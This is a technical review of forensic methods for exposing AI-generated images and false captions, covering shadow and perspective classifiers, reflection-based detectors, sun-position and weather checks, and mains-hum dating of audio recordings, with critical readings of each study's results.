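Three further classifiers never received the pixels:

- The object-shadow classifier received silhouettes. An existing detector found each object and its shadow and reduced them to black-and-white masks.
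- The perspective-field classifier received a map, estimated by another existing model, of which way is up at each pixel and how far the line of sight there points above or below the horizon.
- The line-segment classifier received the straight edges in the image as an unordered list.

Each of these classifiers learned from labelled examples which arrangements are typical of photographs and which are typical of images generated by Kandinsky. None of them explicitly tests whether lines meet at one point.

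The classifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. On images that the prequalifier could not classify confidently, the best geometry classifier reached 0.82 indoors, 0.84 outdoors and 0.80 on a mixture. On images that the prequalifier misclassified, the best score was also 0.82. The classifiers probably did not rely on the same traces as the prequalifier, because those traces were uninformative or misleading on these images. Sarkar and colleagues trained on unselected images and add that training on hard ones would probably have raised the scores.

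An AUC of 0.82 is still low for screening large volumes of images. If the scores of real and generated images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector set to flag 1% of genuine photographs would catch about 15% of generated images at an AUC of 0.82 and about 63% at an AUC of 0.97.

Combining the cues catches more generated images, since some have errors in their shadows and others in their lines. On hard interiors from Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available generator, the line and perspective classifiers each caught about 87% and the shadow classifier caught 65%. All three missed only 2%. These figures cover only generated images, and flagging every image that fails any one classifier would also flag more genuine photographs.

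In the supplement to *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, classifiers trained on Kandinsky's images had widely varying AUCs on images from other generators. The test used photographs from May 2023 to March 2024 and images generated from their captions.

| Generator and scenes | Object-shadow | Perspective fields | Line segments | Pixel-based prequalifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α, indoor | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
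| PixArt-α, outdoor | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, indoor | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, outdoor | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| DeepFloyd, indoor | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| DeepFloyd, outdoor | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The prequalifier beat all three geometry classifiers in every row. These were ordinary images, not the few that the prequalifier could not classify reliably, so geometry looks more useful as a second check on images that get past a pixel-based detector than as a replacement for one. Outdoor shadows, the usual subject of the hand-drawn test, gave some of the weakest results.

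### Broken geometry or different scenes?

If a classifier can separate photographs from generated images using only lines and shadows, the two sets differ in their lines or shadows, but the difference need not be an error. For example, if a generator tended to produce emptier rooms, its images would contain fewer edges, and a classifier could use that to identify them even if every edge were in perfect perspective.

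Sarkar and colleagues tested whether scene composition alone could help distinguish generated images from real ones. They used a simple model based on crude statistics that don't measure whether the geometry is correct, such as the number and average length of line segments, the number of object-shadow pairs and the change in the "up" direction from pixel to pixel. This model reached AUCs of 0.58 to 0.75, so composition does help to some extent. The full classifiers reached 0.82 to 0.98 on the same images. The gap may reflect broken geometry or subtler differences in composition that counts and averages don't capture.

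The photographs themselves can introduce such differences. One of the two outdoor sources was a driving dataset, with images taken along the road from a vehicle. A caption may mention a street and some cars without giving the camera's height or angle, so a generated image can show the scene from a different viewpoint and still be correct.

To see what the classifiers were using, Sarkar and colleagues produced heat maps of the regions that most influenced each decision. Many of the highlighted regions contain errors that a person can confirm, such as two cars on the same street with shadows pointing in different directions. In other examples, they call the problem "difficult to confirm but plausible". They chose the examples for illustration and did not count how often a highlighted region contains a real violation.

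The results for DeepFloyd also count against interpreting the classifiers as purely geometric tests. Classifiers trained on Kandinsky's images performed close to chance on DeepFloyd's, while classifiers trained on DeepFloyd's images detected them reliably but transferred poorly to other generators. A general test of projective geometry would not need retraining for each generator. Either the two generators make different kinds of errors, or the classifiers partly learn the kinds of scenes each generator tends to produce.

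A more direct experiment would change only the physics of a scene, for instance by moving one shadow in a photograph and recording whether the score rises. Sarkar and colleagues came closest to this with composites, in which software had inserted objects into pictures. Their shadow classifier flagged the examples they show, and the heat maps highlighted the misdirected shadows, but there are too few examples to estimate a detection rate.

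All the generators in these tests date from 2023 or earlier. Sarkar and colleagues speculated that correct geometry would require a new kind of generator rather than more training data, whereas Farid thought that larger models might be enough. Benchmarks of later generators are relevant to this disagreement.

### Highlights in the eyes and on the skin

A cornea reflects light like a small curved mirror, so two eyes looking in the same direction at the same distant lamps should show highlights of similar shape in similar places. To test a portrait, an examiner or a program finds the two irises, isolates the bright spots, lays one eye over the other and measures how much the spots overlap. Hu, Li and Lyu applied this idea in 2021 to faces from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading face generators of the time. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Real v Fake image* shows a photograph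 of Scarlett Johansson, whose eyes have consistent reflections, beside a generated face whose reflections do not match.

The test works only on sharp portraits with both eyes open and visible highlights. It can also flag a real photo as fake when a lamp is very close or the nose blocks the light from one eye. Fei, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Specular Reflection Inconsistency for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*, regard such local cues as less reliable now that diffusion models, the successors to GANs, can produce realistic shading. Their detector, SRI-Net, uses the highlights on the whole face.

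SRI-Net starts from the Phong model, a standard approximation in computer graphics that adds a highlight to the shading formula for matte surfaces:

C = T [A + D (N · L) + D (M · V)ⁿ]

C is the colour at one point on the face, T the colour of the skin, A the background light and D the strength of the direct light. N is the surface normal and L points towards the light. The last term is the highlight, which is brightest where the mirror direction of the light, M, points towards the viewer, V. A larger n gives a smaller, sharper highlight. Fei and colleagues argue that generators will have the most trouble with this term because it has the most variables and is the least linear.

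The detector works in five steps:

1. It fits a 3D model to the face, which supplies the surface normals.
2. It estimates the skin's texture by blurring the image and removing the blurred version, on the assumption that light changes gradually across a face and skin detail changes abruptly.
3. It fits the nine smooth lighting patterns that describe a matte surface.
4. It subtracts the fitted matte face from the image, divides by the texture and treats what remains as the highlights.
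5. It spreads the maps of highlights, texture and direct light onto a standard face layout, and a neural network looks for mismatches between them. A second branch of the network receives the original image, and the two together produce the verdict.

Fei and colleagues trained SRI-Net on FaceForensics++, a collection of genuine and manipulated face videos, and tested it on datasets not used in training. Its AUC was 0.875 on the second version of Celeb-DF, a set of face-swapped celebrity videos, and averaged 0.909 over six face-swapping methods in the DF40 dataset. On DiFF, which contains over 500,000 faces made with diffusion models, it averaged 0.868, ranging from 0.808 for edited faces to 0.922 for swapped ones. JPEG compression lowered the DiFF average only to 0.864, noise to 0.855 and blurring to 0.842. The training images had light compression and added noise, so some of this robustness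 may come from training rather than from the physics of highlights.

The team also tested parts of the system separately. On DiFF, a network given only the original image scored 0.660, while the same kind of network given only the highlight map scored 0.739. Using both inputs raised the score to 0.839, and adding texture and direct light raised it to 0.868. Separating out the highlights therefore seems to expose features that transfer to unfamiliar generators better than the raw image does.

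It is harder to establish whether that something is a violation of optics. The highlight map contains everything the matte model fails to capture, including errors in the fitted face, fine skin detail and any traces the generator left. Generators can also learn what highlights look like from photographs, without solving the Phong equation. A computer-rendered face with correct highlights would be a useful control. A detector that measured only optics should pass it, whereas a detector of generator traces might pass or fail it for reasons unrelated to optics.

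SRI-Net made mistakes on some faces that were at extreme angles or partly hidden, because the 3D fit goes wrong there. Separating light from texture takes 0.29 seconds per image, so a million faces would take about 80 hours on one machine.

### When the physics comes from the labels

Kumari, Behrouzi and colleagues, in *Light2Lie* (2026), extend the idea of testing highlights from faces to images of any kind. They treat an image as a surface covered in microscopic mirrors, a model that graphics programmers use to render rough and shiny materials. The strength of the reflection is

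s = D G F ÷ (N · V)

D describes how many of the tiny mirrors point the right way to reflect light to the viewer, G allows for mirrors that block one another, and N · V depends on the angle between the surface and the viewer. F is the share of light that the material reflects at a given angle:

F = F₀ + (1 − F₀)(1 − H · V)⁵

H is the direction halfway between the light and the viewer, and F₀ is the share reflected when light strikes the surface head-on.

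F₀, the fraction of light a material reflects when viewed head-on, is about 0.04 for glass and many plastics and above 0.9 for polished silver. In Light2Lie, Kumari and colleagues trained a network to output 0.04 for every genuine image and 0.96 for every generated one, on the reasoning that generated images look smoother and more reflective. These targets ignore the material shown, so a genuine photograph of a silver spoon has the target 0.04. The network is in effect a real-or-fake classifier and does not measure F₀.

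The other quantities are also stand-ins. The program makes a "height map" from local texture and contrast, uses it to calculate surface normals and roughness, and then constructs the directions of the light and the viewer from the roughness. It does not work out where any lamp in the scene was. A final classifier takes the resulting score and general image features as input. The team also retrains the F₀ network on its worst errors.

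When training and test images came from the same generator, Light2Lie caught 92% to 99% of generated images and wrongly flagged 1% to 9% of genuine ones. Kumari and colleagues then tested it on DreamStudio images without training it on any. This is a fairly mild change, because DreamStudio is a commercial interface to Stable Diffusion, which the team used elsewhere in training. The table shows the shares of generated and genuine images that the detector flagged before and after training on DreamStudio.

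| Type of image | Generated, before | Genuine, before | Generated, after | Genuine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 75% | 51% | 90% | 12% |
| Disasters | 67% | 42% | 90% | 22% |
| Instagram | 45% | 19% | 88% | 29% |
| News | 20% | 5% | 88% | 33% |
| Anime (Pixiv) | 47% | 35% | 83% | 36% |

Before the extra training, a flag multiplied the odds of fabrication by only 1.5 for an artwork and about 4 for a news picture. Kumari and colleagues emphasise F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and report an F1 of 69% for news. But by their definition, a detector that catches 20% of fakes cannot have an F1 above about 33%, so the separate rates are safer to rely on.

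Light2Lie takes less than 3 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough for routine use, but a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 50,000 false alarms per million genuine news pictures. When Light2Lie was trained on DreamStudio, its false alarm rate for news pictures was 33%.

The team attributes Light2Lie's poor result on news images to heavy compression, reduced image size and professional editing, which remove the fine variation that the score depends on. They did not test the effect of compression separately. Still, their explanation suggests that Light2Lie lacks a main advantage of physics-based checks, which is robustness to resizing. Shrinking an image to half its size removes fine texture, but three shadow lines still meet at the same light point.

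Light2Lie also performed poorly on images with small, deliberate changes to their pixels. Against two standard methods of attacking classifiers, it still caught every generated image, but its F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.73 imply that 43% to 48% of the images it flagged were genuine.

Kumari and colleagues also compared versions of the system on StyleGAN faces. A version with only general image features was 89.9% accurate, one with only the "physics" features was 98.1% accurate, and the full system was 97.3% accurate. They conclude that the detector relies on physical characteristics, but the "physics" version includes a trained classifier, because the F₀ network takes general image features as input and learned from the real and fake labels. F₀ alone was also as accurate as the complete reflection score (98.07%), so the height map, roughness and light directions added no measurable accuracy on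 that test.

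## Dataset tests: claimed time and place against the sun and weather archives

To test the time and place in a photograph's caption, an examiner calculates where the sun stood at that moment and compares the result with the picture. The examiner can also compare the weather in the picture with archived records.

### Calculating the sun's position

For any place and time, the sun's altitude h follows from

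sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

Here φ is the latitude of the place. The declination δ is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead at noon, and it ranges from 23.44 degrees south in late December to 23.44 degrees north in late June. The hour angle H is the angle through which the Earth has turned since solar noon, when the sun is highest. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so H is −45 degrees three hours before solar noon and 45 degrees three hours after.

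At the equinox δ is 0, and the formula simplifies to sin h = cos φ cos H. At 50 degrees north, cos φ is 0.643, so the sun's altitude at solar noon is 40 degrees. An upright object on level ground casts a shadow 1 ÷ tan h times its height, which is 1.19 times at noon. Three hours later, sin h is 0.455, so the altitude is 27 degrees and the shadow is 1.96 times the object's height.

A second formula gives the sun's compass direction, as an angle A from due south:

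tan A = sin H ÷ (sin φ cos H − cos φ tan δ)

In the example the sun is due south at noon and 52.5 degrees west of south three hours later.

Both formulas use solar time, which can differ from clock time by more than an hour. Each degree of longitude from the time zone's reference meridian shifts solar noon by 4 minutes. The Earth's tilt and elliptical orbit shift it by up to about 16 minutes, depending on the date, and daylight saving time adds an hour. In Paris in summer, the sun is highest shortly before 2 p.m. An examiner who forgets daylight saving time puts the sun 15 degrees of hour angle away from its true position, which is enough to make a genuine photograph fail the check.

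### Other times and places with the same shadow

The shadow that is 1.96 times the object's height at 3 p.m. solar time is just as long at 9 a.m. An examiner who knows which way the camera faced can tell the two times apart, because the sun is in the southeast in the morning and the southwest in the afternoon. Dates also come in pairs on which the sun follows nearly the same path across the sky. Its declination is nearly the same on 21 April and 22 August, for example, so neither its height nor its direction can separate those dates, and the examiner would need another clue, such as the state of the trees.

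The sun's position can also match in different places. Beijing and Madrid are at almost the same latitude, so the sun is in nearly the same position in both cities at 3 p.m. solar time on the same day. A false caption that says a Beijing photograph was taken in Madrid, and gives the corresponding local time, will pass any check of the sun's position.

If the examiner knows the exact moment but not the place, a shadow's length narrows the search to a ring. At any moment the sun is directly overhead at one point on Earth, and its altitude falls by one degree for every 111 kilometres from that point. Every place where the sun's altitude is 40 degrees is therefore 50 degrees, or about 5,560 kilometres, from that point.

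Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder*, a free program from a group that investigates events using public sources, draws this ring on a world map. The user enters the date, the time and either the sun's altitude or the lengths of an object and its shadow. The lengths can be in pixels, because only their ratio matters. A bright line marks the places that match exactly, and a band around it allows for an error of 20%. If a shadow is 1.19 times as long as the object's height and the measured ratio could be off by 20% either way, the sun's altitude could be anywhere from 35 to 46 degrees, and the possible places fill a band almost 1,300 kilometres across.

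A ring that crosses several continents rarely identifies a place, but it can rule one out. Bellingcat suggests using the program as a "What If?" tool. If the caption names a city far from the ring at every plausible hour, the caption is wrong. To test a particular city in more detail, investigators often use SunCalc, a website that shows the sun's path for a chosen place and date, though Bellingcat notes that it can confirm a location only by trial and error.

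The lengths have to be accurate, and a picture usually distorts them. *Shadow analysis #1*, by the Belgian cyber-defence laboratory Cylab, used an object and shadow measured on the spot and recovered the correct time, 13:13 on 18 March 2025. The measured lengths, 107 and 140 centimetres, give a solar altitude of 37.4 degrees. *Shadow analysis #2* estimated the lengths in the same example from the photograph and got 44.56 degrees, about 7 degrees too high. Cylab concluded that the sun was that high only in July and August. The formula above instead gives early April and early September for the same place, which is also wrong.

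### ImageGuard: a test on 200 photographs

*Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2018) tests whether the sun's position can expose false captions. Most earlier methods needed at least two shadows, but the paper's program, ImageGuard, needs only one upright object, such as a lamppost or a standing person, and its shadow on level ground.

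ImageGuard corrects for perspective by working out where the foot of the object, its top and the tip of its shadow lie in the scene. Suppose a level camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 1.5 metres above the ground. In pixels from the image centre, the foot of a post is at (0, −150), its top at (0, −50) and the tip of its shadow at (100, −200). The foot is then 1,000 × 1.5 ÷ 150 = 10 metres ahead of the camera, and the tip of the shadow is 7.5 metres ahead and 0.75 metres to the right. This makes the post 1 metre tall and its shadow 2.61 metres long, so the sun's altitude is 21 degrees. Using the pixel lengths directly would have given 42 degrees. The camera's height does not affect the result, since doubling it would double both calculated lengths.

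The same points show that the sun is 17 degrees to the left of where the camera faces. If the phone's compass recorded 200 degrees, the sun's azimuth is 183 degrees. ImageGuard also uses the phone's tilt sensor to correct for a camera tilted up or down.

Li and colleagues collected 200 photographs from 16 cities in China, Japan and the United States, taken with ten smartphones. They used the true metadata as 200 true claims. They made false claims by changing only the time of day (to a random time between 8:00 and 17:00), the date (to a random date within a year) or the latitude (to a random value between 25 and 50 degrees north). This gave 200 false claims of each type, and they repeated the random draw five times.

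They tried several rules for accepting a claim. The combined difference in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in altitude and azimuth.

| Rule for accepting a claim | True claims accepted | False claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude within 3.2 degrees | 89% | 77% |
| Combined difference within 9.4 degrees | 94% | 81.6% |
| Combined difference within 9.4 degrees and altitude within 5 degrees | 92.5% | 91.5% |

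The last rule has a false alarm rate of 7.5%. A failure multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 0.915 ÷ 0.075, or about 12, and a pass divides them by about 11. A pass is informative here because a randomly chosen false claim usually puts the sun in the wrong part of the sky. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same 200 photographs, so the rule would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

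The sun check misses small changes to the time, date or location. For New York, Li and colleagues calculated that a false time must be off by at least 16 minutes to be detected at noon on 21 June, when the sun's direction changes fastest, and by at least 40 minutes at 9 a.m. on 21 December. A false date must be off by at least 13 days at noon on 21 March, but by 48 days at 9 a.m. on 21 June, because the sun's declination barely changes around the solstice. A false location must be more than about 400 miles from the true one.

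Li and colleagues also applied the method to a video of an explosion filmed in Baoding, China, in April 2017. That June, it circulated as footage of an explosion in Xuzhou at 16:50 on 15 June. At the claimed time and place, the sun's altitude was 29.1 degrees, so shadows should have been 1.8 times as long as the objects were tall. They had no metadata for the video, so they estimated the focal length from the picture and assumed that the camera was tilted by no more than 10 degrees. They calculated that the sun's altitude was between 52 and 58 degrees, which corresponds to shadows only 0.6 to 0.8 times as long as the objects were tall.

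Li and colleagues concluded that the date and location were false, but the difference shows only that at least one of the time, date and place is wrong. On the same day in Xuzhou, the sun was about 55 degrees high at 14:45, so the video would have passed if the caption had given that time.

Much of the remaining error comes from the scene. A 5-degree slope or a post leaning by 5 degrees can shift the estimated altitude by up to 5 degrees, the entire allowance. An examiner who has identified the location can visit it and measure the slope. Distance also affects accuracy. In simulated photographs with marking errors at a noise level of 4 pixels, the average altitude error reached 1.9 degrees for an object 10 metres away, and Li and colleagues recommend using closer objects.

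### Neural networks that estimate the sun and the weather

Many outdoor pictures have no upright object with a complete shadow. Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Detection of Metadata Tampering through Discrepancy between Image Content and Metadata*, trained a neural network to estimate the sun's altitude, the temperature, the humidity and the weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy) from the whole picture. A program then calculates the sun's altitude for the claimed time and place, retrieves the other three values from the Weather Underground archive and measures how far these values differ from the network's estimates.

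The training data came from 538 public webcams, with about 1,000 images from each, and the test data from 100 other webcams, with ten images from each. If the same cameras were used for both, a network could memorise how a particular view looks in winter. Chen and colleagues also checked each camera's stated location by confirming that its pictures changed between night and day at the calculated sunrise and sunset times.

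The typical (root-mean-square) errors were 10.8 degrees for the sun's altitude, 6.9 °C for temperature and 15 percentage points for humidity. The network misclassified the weather in 24% of images. An earlier version that estimated only the weather recognised 89% of sunny scenes but only 46% of rainy ones, and labelled a third of the rainy scenes cloudy.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on false timestamps by shifting the times of half the test images. The table gives the AUC for each type of evidence.

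| Shift in the timestamp | Sun's altitude | Humidity | Temperature | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 6 hours | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 1 day | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 6 days | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 1 month | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 6 months | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The sun's altitude helps detect a wrong hour but not a wrong day, since the sun follows almost the same path the next day. Weather changes from day to day and is the best evidence for detecting shifts of up to two months, while temperature is best for detecting a wrong season. When Chen and colleagues combined all four types of evidence to detect random shifts of between an hour and a year, the AUC was 0.855. False locations were harder to detect. Even with a shift of 1,000 kilometres, no single type of evidence exceeded an AUC of 0.70.

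ImageGuard's average altitude error of about 3 degrees is much smaller than the network's, but its photographs all had a suitable object and shadow. The network can give an estimate for any outdoor picture, including one taken under cloud, without anyone marking points.

Padilha and colleagues (2021) built a network that does not use weather archives. *GT-Loc* (Shatwell, Dave and colleagues, 2025) reports that this network receives the photograph, the claimed time, the claimed coordinates and a satellite image of the place, and classifies the combination as consistent or inconsistent. On a large benchmark with altered hours and months, it was 81.1% accurate, compared with 59.0% for previous work. If the errors fell equally on true and false timestamps, it would wrongly flag about 19 of every 100 true ones. Its results are also harder to verify than ImageGuard's, because an examiner can remeasure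 a shadow but cannot retrace what the network has learned about how scenes look at a given hour and month.

Other systems estimate when a picture was taken without needing a claimed time to test. *GT-Loc* describes one that predicts the hour, month and location from the picture alone, by finding the learned descriptions of times and places that best match the picture. *GTPred* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, notes that earlier methods depended on a visible sky, known coordinates or outside databases.

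General-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, are poor at estimating the time of day from a photograph. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, with few landmarks and little text. The best model was within an hour of the true local time for 34% of the photographs, while graduates in geology and geography were for 58% and undergraduates for 42%. The lowest average error of any model was 3 hours 36 minutes, compared with 1 hour 36 minutes for the graduates.

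The models made some mistakes that a careless examiner might also make. They confused sunrise with sunset, which in one case led to an error of 11 hours, and they misjudged the sun's height in narrow streets, where buildings hid or distorted the shadows. They also guessed round hours and popular evening times too often. GPT-5-mini named the right season for 60% of the photographs in which sun and shadows were the main clue, but was within an hour of the right time for fewer than 25%. It may have recognised summer light without working out the sun's position. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, especially if they can run a solar calculator.

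### Weather records and local conditions

Past weather is as easy to look up as the sun's position. Amped Software's *How to verify image metadata authenticity using Amped Authenticate* (2019) demonstrates both checks on a photograph from Trieste, Italy, whose metadata gave the coordinates and a time of 20:34 on 30 May 2019. A map showed the sun setting over the sea at that moment, as in the picture. The company then looked up that day's weather in the archive on Meteoblue's website.

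A mismatch with a weather archive is harder to interpret. A weather station measures conditions where it stands, and a summer shower can soak one district while an airport 10 kilometres away stays dry. Some archives give values that a computer model calculated for a grid square several kilometres wide, which smooths out such showers. Air also cools by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre of altitude, so a station 300 metres below the scene may be about 2 °C warmer.

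Cloud reports cause the most trouble for shadow checks. A mostly cloudy sky still has gaps, and a photographer may wait for one, so sharp shadows on a day the archive lists as cloudy are weak evidence against a photograph. They are much stronger evidence if every station in the region reported thick, unbroken cloud at the claimed hour. Deep fresh snow during a heatwave would be stronger still. Wet pavement when the archive reports no rain proves little, because the rain may have stopped an hour earlier.

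Records can also be missing because stations lose power, close or stop reporting. Wars and hurricanes can cause all three, and they also produce plenty of disputed footage. Weather satellites can fill some of the gaps because they photograph the clouds over most of the world several times an hour, but their images cannot show whether rain reached a particular street. An examiner should not treat a missing record as evidence for or against the footage, and should check whether the archive uses local or universal time before making any comparison.

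### Coverage

All 200 photographs in Li and colleagues' study had an upright object, a shadow and complete phone metadata. Bellingcat warns that social media sites tend to remove metadata and that the time of posting often differs from the time of capture. Without a compass reading, the examiner has to work out the camera's direction from landmarks or use only the sun's altitude. Night scenes, interiors and overcast days have no usable sun. Neither Li and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured how many ordinary photographs their checks would cover.

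A study of sound recordings shows how low coverage can be. When a propeller aircraft flies over, the pitch of its engine falls along a curve that depends on where the microphone is. Many aircraft broadcast their positions, and volunteers archive them, so a program can predict the curve for each possible place and look for the best match to the recording. *AircraftWitness* (Atallah, 2026) tested three such programs on recordings that were not chosen for their aircraft noise.

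At 24 new places, using clips in which an aircraft clearly passes, the best program located recordings to within a kilometre at 4 places, compared with the 0.57 expected from random guessing. It located none when Atallah supplied the wrong time or another place's audio, so the method does detect a real signal. But on 1,600 randomly chosen public recordings, no program gave more than 20 answers or more than 2 correct ones, even with the start time and a 20-kilometre square to search. When used to check the stated times and places in a bird-sound archive, the method favoured the stated values for only about one in 40 of the recordings in which it detected an aircraft. A similar test for the sun would need randomly chosen photographs with independently known times and places.

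False alarms would also limit routine use. If 1% of the suitable photographs on a platform had false captions like those in Li and colleagues' study, about eight in nine of ImageGuard's flags would be wrong.

### When the picture is fabricated

ImageGuard's results apply to genuine photographs with false captions. Li and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the picture, or at least its shadows, and leave altered pictures to other methods. If someone has pasted a person into a real street scene, the street's shadows may still match the true sun, and an examiner can test the caption as usual by measuring a lamppost in the background. A wholly generated picture has no true capture time or place, so the test's usefulness depends on how often the picture's sun happens to match the caption.

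As a rough estimate, suppose the sun were placed at random, with every position in the sky equally likely. It would fall within 9.4 degrees of a given point about 1.3% of the time (1 − cos 9.4°), so it would fail the check almost 99% of the time.

That estimate is too optimistic, because at any one latitude the sun's possible positions over a year cover only about 40% of the sky. Spreading the random suns evenly over that area raises the chance of a match to about 3.4%. The chance is higher still if the generated picture also suits the claimed season. At 50 degrees north on the equinox, for example, the sun is within 9.4 degrees of any given midday position for about 75 minutes of the 12-hour day, so a random daytime hour would match about 10% of the time. For comparison, 18.4% of the false claims in Li and colleagues' study passed the 9.4-degree rule, partly because each changed only one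 fact.

If a generated street matches no real place, the examiner also cannot find north and can check only the sun's altitude. This is a weak check because 13% of the sky lies within 5 degrees of an altitude of 40 degrees.

The sun's position in generated images is unlikely to be random. Generators learn from photographs, which people take mostly in daylight and often when the sun is low and the light attractive. A prompt that asks for late afternoon will tend to produce long shadows, which fit a caption claiming that time of day. Measuring the actual rate of chance matches would require a large set of generated images whose prompts specify a time and place.

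A fabricator can also make the picture first and then write a caption to fit it. They can work out the sun's height from a shadow, look up when the sun was at that height in the chosen city, and claim that time. They can use the same weather archives as examiners to check whether the day was dry. A fabricator who builds the scene in 3D graphics software can enter the sun's exact position, and one who wants to avoid the shadow check can ask a generator for an overcast sky and claim a cloudy day. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss metadata carefully matched to the weather.

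A fabricator who invents an event can choose any hour that fits the picture. A real event restricts that choice, because the picture has to show the right sun for that hour and that street. The explosion in Xuzhou had a known time, so whoever reused the Baoding video could not move it to an hour that matched the shadows.

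## Experiments on audio: mains hum, room echo and the vocal tract

Mains hum can sometimes date a recording to the second, far more precisely than a shadow can date a photograph. Room echo and the speaker's throat and mouth also shape the sound of speech, and researchers have tried to use these effects to expose synthetic voices.

### Matching the hum to the grid

The current in a power grid completes 50 cycles a second in most of the world and 60 in most of the Americas. The exact frequency drifts as supply and demand change, and the drift is the same across the whole grid. Heaton (2022) explains in *How to date a recording using background electrical noise* that the frequency in Britain normally stays between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz and is the same in Glasgow as in London. The current makes parts of fridges, fans, lights and power adaptors vibrate, and microphones pick up the faint sound. This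 hum also has harmonics, which are tones at multiples of the basic frequency, such as 100 and 150 Hz.

The analysis has four steps:

1. A band-pass filter removes everything outside a narrow range, such as 49.8 to 50.2 Hz. If the device did not record such low sounds, the examiner can filter around 100 Hz and halve the result.
2. A program divides the recording into overlapping windows of 8 or 16 seconds, each starting a second after the last, and calculates how strong each frequency is within the window.
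3. The program finds the strongest frequency in each window. A 16-second window gives values only every 0.0625 Hz, which is too coarse, so the program fits a parabola through the highest value and its two neighbours. If the strengths at 49.9375, 50 and 50.0625 Hz are 6, 10 and 8, the parabola peaks at 50.0104 Hz.
4. The program slides the resulting curve along a log of the grid's frequency and calculates the correlation at each position. A correlation of 1 means that the two curves rise and fall together exactly, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

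The table gives invented readings for a 50 Hz grid, in thousandths of a hertz above or below 50.

| Seconds from the start | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | +12 | +15 | +9 | +2 | −4 | −1 |
| Grid log at the claimed time | +11 | +16 | +9 | +3 | −5 | −1 |
| Grid log an hour later | −3 | +4 | +1 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Same recording with a minute cut out | +12 | +15 | +9 | −14 | −18 | −15 |

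The recording's correlation with the log is 0.99 at the claimed time and 0.22 an hour later. In the last row, someone has removed a minute of speech after the third reading. The frequency then drops by 23 thousandths of a hertz in ten seconds, although according to Heaton it rarely changes by much more than one thousandth in a second. The correlation at the claimed time is still 0.95 because both curves happen to fall, so the examiner should also look at the differences between the recording and the log, which are at most 1 before the cut and between 13 and 17 after it.

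A shorter cut may barely change the hum's frequency, but it will usually break the wave at the join. Removing 1.007 seconds of a 50 Hz hum removes 50.35 cycles, so the wave skips about a third of a cycle. An examiner can look for this skip without a log of the grid's frequency.

### How long a recording must be

A short stretch of hum resembles many others, so researchers have usually asked for at least ten minutes. Huijbregtse and Geradts (2009) discuss the limits of the method below that length and recommend correlation over squared differences as a measure of fit. Correlation has the advantage of being unaffected by a constant offset. If a recorder's clock is wrong by one part in 10,000, every reading shifts by 0.005 Hz, but the shape of the curve stays the same.

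Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, point out that the ten-minute rule lacks theoretical and experimental support. They took segments from a week of grid data and searched the rest of the week for similar ones. Segments of one or two minutes had many close matches, even without noise. The length of the recording mattered most, followed by the length of the log. Measuring the grid frequency more often made little difference because it drifts slowly.

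Testing a claimed time is therefore easier than finding an unknown one, because a week contains 604,800 possible starting seconds and a claimed minute contains only 60. A 30-second clip from social media is hard to place within a whole week, but its hum might still show that the time given in its caption is wrong.

Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, tested claimed times for 40 sound recordings. Their best method obtained a usable hum curve from 38% of the recordings, compared with 10% for the standard windowed method described above. On this small set of usable recordings, it perfectly separated true times from false times and from recordings without hum (an AUC of 1.0), and it could find an unknown time to within a second in a 24-hour log. Across all 40 recordings, most of which had no clear hum, the AUC was 0.774.

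### Batteries, movement and compression

A recorder plugged into the mains almost always picks up the grid's frequency electrically. *Factors Affecting ENF Capture in Audio* (Hajj-Ahmad, Wong and colleagues, 2018) studied battery-powered recorders, which depend mainly on audible hum. For these, an appliance has to make a sound, and being near electric cables is not enough. In one earlier experiment, the hum carried 10 metres from its source into another room.

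Hajj-Ahmad and colleagues recorded for two minutes at each of 25 spots on one floor of a university building. The hum matched the grid well (a correlation above 0.8) at only six spots around 120 Hz, but at most spots around 240 Hz. Sound waves from several appliances can reinforce one another in one part of a room and cancel out in another. Different microphone models in the same room also picked up different harmonics.

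Movement causes more trouble for news footage, which people often film while walking. If someone walks towards a humming fridge at half a metre a second, the Doppler effect raises a 60 Hz tone by about 0.087 Hz. This shift is larger than the grid's own drift in many recordings. In typical runs of the experiment, the correlation was 0.97 for a recorder lying still, 0.90 when someone paced back and forth over one metre, and 0.37 over four metres. A recorder in someone's pocket worked well while they stood still, but walking made the hum impossible to extract.

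Compression can remove any remaining mains hum. Hajj-Ahmad and colleagues say that Adaptive Multi-Rate, a format designed for phone calls, can prevent a recording from capturing the hum, and Wyton and Rehman warn that the hum weakens further when sharing platforms re-encode a recording.

### Two criminal trials

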